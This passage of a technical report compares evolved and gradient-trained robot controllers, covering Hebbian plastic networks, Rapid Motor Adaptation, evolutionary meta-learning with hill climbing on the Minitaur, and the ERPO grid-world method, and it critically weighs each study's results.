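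A real robot couldn't use the study's selection procedure, because testing 1,024 controllers 100 times each takes more than 100,000 trials, compared with the 8 that Intelligent Trial and Error typically needed. The study therefore tests whether the collection contains a good controller, and a robot would still need an efficient way to find it.

### Networks that rewrite their own weights

A robot with a repertoire needs some trials to find a suitable gait, while a plastic network changes its own weights as it runs, without needing a score. Van Diggelen and colleagues' swarm robots used plastic networks with Hebbian rules, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb.

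Dario Floreano and Joseba Urzelai explored the idea around 2000 with small wheeled robots. Their networks started each trial with random weights and changed them by Hebbian rules that evolution chose. In *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, Najarro and Risi (2020) call this the work closest to their own, but note that it used only four types of rule, 12 neurons and a simple navigation task.

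Najarro and Risi gave each of 12,288 connections its own rule. Each rule had five numbers, so OpenAI's evolution strategy (ES) had to find 61,440 of them. The weights started every trial at random values. For comparison, they used the same ES to train a network of the same shape with fixed weights.

Both networks controlled a simulated four-legged robot. During training, the robot was either intact or had a damaged right front leg. In the final test, the damage was to the left front leg instead. These are the average distances over 100 trials for the best controllers from one run of evolution:

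| Robot | Plastic network | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1,051 | 1,604 |
| Right front leg damaged (seen in training) | 1,019 | 1,431 |
| Left front leg damaged (new) | 452 | 68 |

The fixed network walked farther than the plastic network on both robots used in training. With the new damage, the fixed network's distance fell by 96 per cent, while the plastic network's fell by 57 per cent. The plastic network received no reward during the trial and took 30 to 80 steps to turn its random weights into useful ones.

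Because ES trained both networks, the difference must come from the plasticity rather than from evolution. But the plastic networks' results with the new damage varied widely, and some of the evolved rules didn't generalize. The fixed network also had no memory, so it couldn't detect that a leg had stopped responding, and a network with memory would have been a harder test.

### Plastic networks on real legs

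In *Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks for Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Leung, Haomachai and colleagues (2025) used ES to train three kinds of controller for a six-legged, 18-joint robot modelled on a dung beetle: a network with fixed weights, a plastic network, and an LSTM, a common type of network with memory. All three learned to walk in simulation, and the LSTM scored slightly higher than the others.

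The researchers then loaded the best three controllers of each kind onto the real robot. The fastest plastic network moved the robot at about 7 cm per second, while the fixed networks and the LSTMs barely moved it in 20 seconds. With the plastic network, the robot also started walking when its feet touched the ground and stopped when someone picked it up.

A second robot, modelled on a gecko, had four legs and 16 joints, and its plastic network had trained only on flat ground with an intact body:

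| Test on the real robot | Speed |
|---|---|
| Flat ground | 12 cm per second |
| Wooden blocks of uneven height | 6 cm per second |
| One leg locked (left front or right hind) | 5 cm per second |
| Both front legs locked | 4 cm per second |

Leung and colleagues did not test the other two networks on the gecko robot, so the results from that robot don't show how much of this resilience came from plasticity.

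The paper suggests that the LSTM overfitted the simulator because too few of its values change during a trial. It had only 120 such values, all in its memory, while the plastic network had 4,352 changing weights, although evolution optimized about 22,000 parameters for each.

A simpler explanation is that the simulator did not vary during training. Leung and colleagues left out domain randomization to show that plasticity could work without it. But memory helps a controller cope with different physics mainly if the controller was trained on different physics, as in Peng and colleagues' randomized training. Leung and colleagues also mention a study of walking robots in which a similar network with memory, combined with randomization, generalized best to unfamiliar bodies. So the dung beetle experiment shows that plasticity can replace some of the variation in training, but not that it works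 better than memory trained with that variation.

They also left out PPO because they had designed the reward for ES, and a fair comparison would have required a separate reward for PPO. This reason is sound, given Milano and Nolfi's results with different rewards, but their experiments don't show how a gradient-trained controller would have done on the same robots.

### Changing weights without learning

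Dittrich, van Diggelen and Floreano (2026), in *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion*, provide some PPO scores, though only for simulated robots in unchanged conditions. Their plastic networks had one hidden layer of 16 neurons. In the version below, the rules used average activity over ten steps and changed the weights only every fourth step:

| Controller | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2D |
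|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved, plastic | 4,100 | 7,394 | 4,047 |
| Evolved, fixed weights | 4,186 | 3,169 | 4,311 |
| Evolved, with memory | 3,677 | 4,455 | 4,066 |
| PPO, 16 hidden neurons | 2,641 | 3,723 | 4,023 |
| PPO, two layers of 64 | 4,069 | 9,645 | 7,948 |

Plasticity more than doubled an evolved network's score on HalfCheetah but made little difference on the other two tasks. A larger PPO network scored highest on HalfCheetah and Walker2D. Dittrich and colleagues treat the PPO scores only as reference points, since the methods differ in many ways and PPO ran with its default settings.

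In the version shown in the table, the weights changed quickly at the start of a trial and then almost stopped. Switching off the Hebbian rule after that made little difference, which suggests that the network had tuned itself once. When the rule changed the weights at every step without averaging, they kept oscillating, and switching the rule off caused a sharp drop in reward.

In the second case, the oscillating weights seem to have been part of the walking rhythm. The weights of Leung and colleagues' plastic networks also moved in cycles while the robots walked. A plastic network may therefore walk better partly because its rules produce a rhythm, so good performance doesn't always show that the network has learned something about its new conditions.

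### What gradients offer instead

Gradients can train plastic networks too. Najarro and Risi describe earlier work that used backpropagation to learn how strongly each connection should change, but every connection followed the same basic rule. Evolution makes it easier to give each connection its own rule, because it uses only the final score, without tracing how thousands of small weight changes affected it.

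The more common gradient-trained alternative keeps the weights fixed and changes an input. Rapid Motor Adaptation, from Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, resembles the context-aware controllers that push boxes with a robot arm. It trains in two phases, both in simulation:

1. Train a walking controller that receives its usual sensor readings along with information about the current conditions, such as friction, payload and motor strength.
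2. Train a second network, the adaptation module, to estimate this information from the robot's recent movements, since a real robot can't read it from the simulator.

On the robot, the module keeps updating its estimate, and the controller changes its gait to match. Kumar and colleagues loaded both onto an A1, a four-legged robot, without further training. The robot crossed rocks, sand, stairs, long vegetation and slippery ground.

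This is a broader demonstration on real terrain than any with a plastic network, but it depends on varied training. The module can estimate only the kinds of change included in the simulator, whereas the gecko robot was trained with an intact body and still walked when its legs were locked. No study here tests a plastic network and an adaptation module on the same robot.

The benefit in all these experiments comes from the adaptive design. Evolved networks with fixed weights did badly on the dung beetle robot, and on OpenAI's robot hand, gradient-trained networks without memory did worse than those with memory. Evolution is useful here because it can train unusual designs with little extra work.

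### Learning a good place to start

If a stored gait or a self-adjusting network isn't enough, the robot can resume learning. An ordinary controller may be a poor starting point for further learning, as Mouret and colleagues' simulated gaits were for local search on the real robot.

Meta-learning trains the starting point itself. Let $f^T(\theta)$ be the score of a controller with weights $\theta$ under conditions $T$, and let $U(\theta, T)$ be the weights after a short period of adaptation there. Training then looks for

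$$\theta_{\text{meta}} = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_T\left[f^T\left(U(\theta, T)\right)\right]$$

Suppose one controller scores 6 on average in new conditions and improves to 7 after 50 trials, while another scores 5 and improves to 9. Domain randomization selects the first controller and meta-learning selects the second, because only meta-learning optimizes the score after adaptation.

Song, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Rapidly Adaptable Legged Robots via Evolutionary Meta-Learning*, compared an evolutionary version with a gradient-based one on the Minitaur, a four-legged robot with eight motors. Both trained in a simulator that varied mass, friction, battery voltage, motor strength and delays. In the evolutionary version, the robot adapts by hill climbing:

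1. Make ten slightly altered copies of the current controller.
2. Run each copy on the robot for about three seconds.
3. Continue with the best copy, or keep the current controller if none of them scored higher.
4. Repeat until the robot has done five rounds.

This takes 50 trials, or 150 seconds of walking. The gradient-based version also used 50 trials, 25 for each of two policy-gradient steps.

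Song and colleagues tested the real robot under two changed conditions. In the first, they lowered the battery voltage to 10 volts, well below the training range of 14.8 to 16.8, and attached 500 grams to one side, which made the robot turn instead of walking straight. In the second, they replaced its rubber feet with tennis balls. Hill climbing doubled the score in the first test and clearly increased the walking distance in the second. The gradient-based version started at about the same level but didn't improve in the first test and got worse in the second.

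### Why hill climbing tolerates falls

On a real legged robot, the same controller can score very differently between trials. Suppose five variants of a controller would normally score 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, but the best one slips and scores −50. Hill climbing picks the variant that scored 8 and loses very little. A gradient estimate that averages the raw scores would move strongly away from the variant that slipped. Ranking the scores, as OpenAI's ES does, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

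Song and colleagues prove that, on an idealized fitness landscape with a single peak, hill climbing still makes progress even if some copies in every round receive arbitrarily bad scores, provided there are enough copies. They also found that, in a noisy simulator, testing many different copies once each generally produced larger improvements than testing fewer copies several times each and averaging the scores.

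Evolution contributed a way to prepare a controller for hill climbing. The ES used for meta-training can do this because it needs only the score after adaptation. Gradient-based meta-learning usually has to calculate how a change in the starting weights affects the adapted ones, which it can't do when adaptation means picking the best of ten copies, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the choice the same.

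But the experiment doesn't show that gradient-trained controllers can't adapt. A robot could apply hill climbing to a controller trained with PPO, and Song and colleagues report no such test. In their simulations, a controller trained by policy gradient with domain randomization did very well without adapting, and better than the gradient-based meta-learner. On the real robot, the adapted controller outperformed one trained by ES with domain randomization, but they did not compare it with the strongest gradient-trained alternative.

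### Retraining when the map changes

Paul and Deshmukh (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest*, consider larger changes, such as new walls in a warehouse, where the old route may no longer exist. Their method, Evolutionary Robust Policy Optimization (ERPO), stores the probability of every action in every position. It updates them with the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how successful types spread through a population:

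$$\pi_{i+1}(s,a) = \frac{\pi_i(s,a)\,f(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \pi_i(s,a')\,f(s,a')}$$

Here $\pi_i(s,a)$ is the probability of action $a$ in position $s$ after $i$ rounds, and $f(s,a)$ is the average return of the trials that included that choice. Suppose turning left and turning right each start with a probability of 0.5 and have average returns of 9 and 3. The probability of turning left rises to 0.75 after one round and 0.9 after two. Early in retraining, the agent also follows its old controller part of the time, and this share shrinks with every round.

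Paul and Deshmukh tested ERPO on five kinds of grid world, each with three levels of added holes, cliffs, walls or lava. They compared it with three gradient-based methods: PPO, A2C, and DQN, which learns the value of each action. They trained each of the three in the changed world twice, once from scratch and once starting from a controller for the original world. They also compared ERPO with a version of PPO that used domain randomization.

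ERPO usually needed the fewest steps to find a good route. Its advantage was largest in the worlds with walls and lava, where even the next-best methods, A2C and PPO with domain randomization, needed up to ten times as many steps. Starting from the old controller helped the gradient-based methods somewhat, and A2C trained this way beat ERPO on the easiest cliff level. On the harder cliff levels, most of the gradient-based methods never converged on a good route.

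Despite its name, ERPO provides little evidence about evolved controllers, because it uses no population of networks and no mutation. It raises the probability of an action whose return is above the average for that position, much as PPO does with the advantage. Under the definitions this report uses for robots, ERPO is neither evolved nor gradient-trained.

The methods also differ in how they store their controllers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the update rule. A table can change the choice in one square without affecting any other, while a change to a neural network's weights can alter its behaviour everywhere. A fairer comparison would be with Q-learning, an ordinary reinforcement learning method that can also use a table. Paul and Deshmukh report only one result for it, on a grid of 100 by 100 squares, where the average path was 118 steps for Q-learning, 116 for ERPO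 and 122 for PPO. These differences are small, and they are in the length of the final route rather than how quickly each method found it.

ERPO's speed therefore seems to come from the table and from reusing the old controller, neither of which requires evolution. So far the method works only with a limited number of separate positions and actions. Controlling the joints of a walking robot would require a version for continuous spaces, which Paul and Deshmukh are working on.
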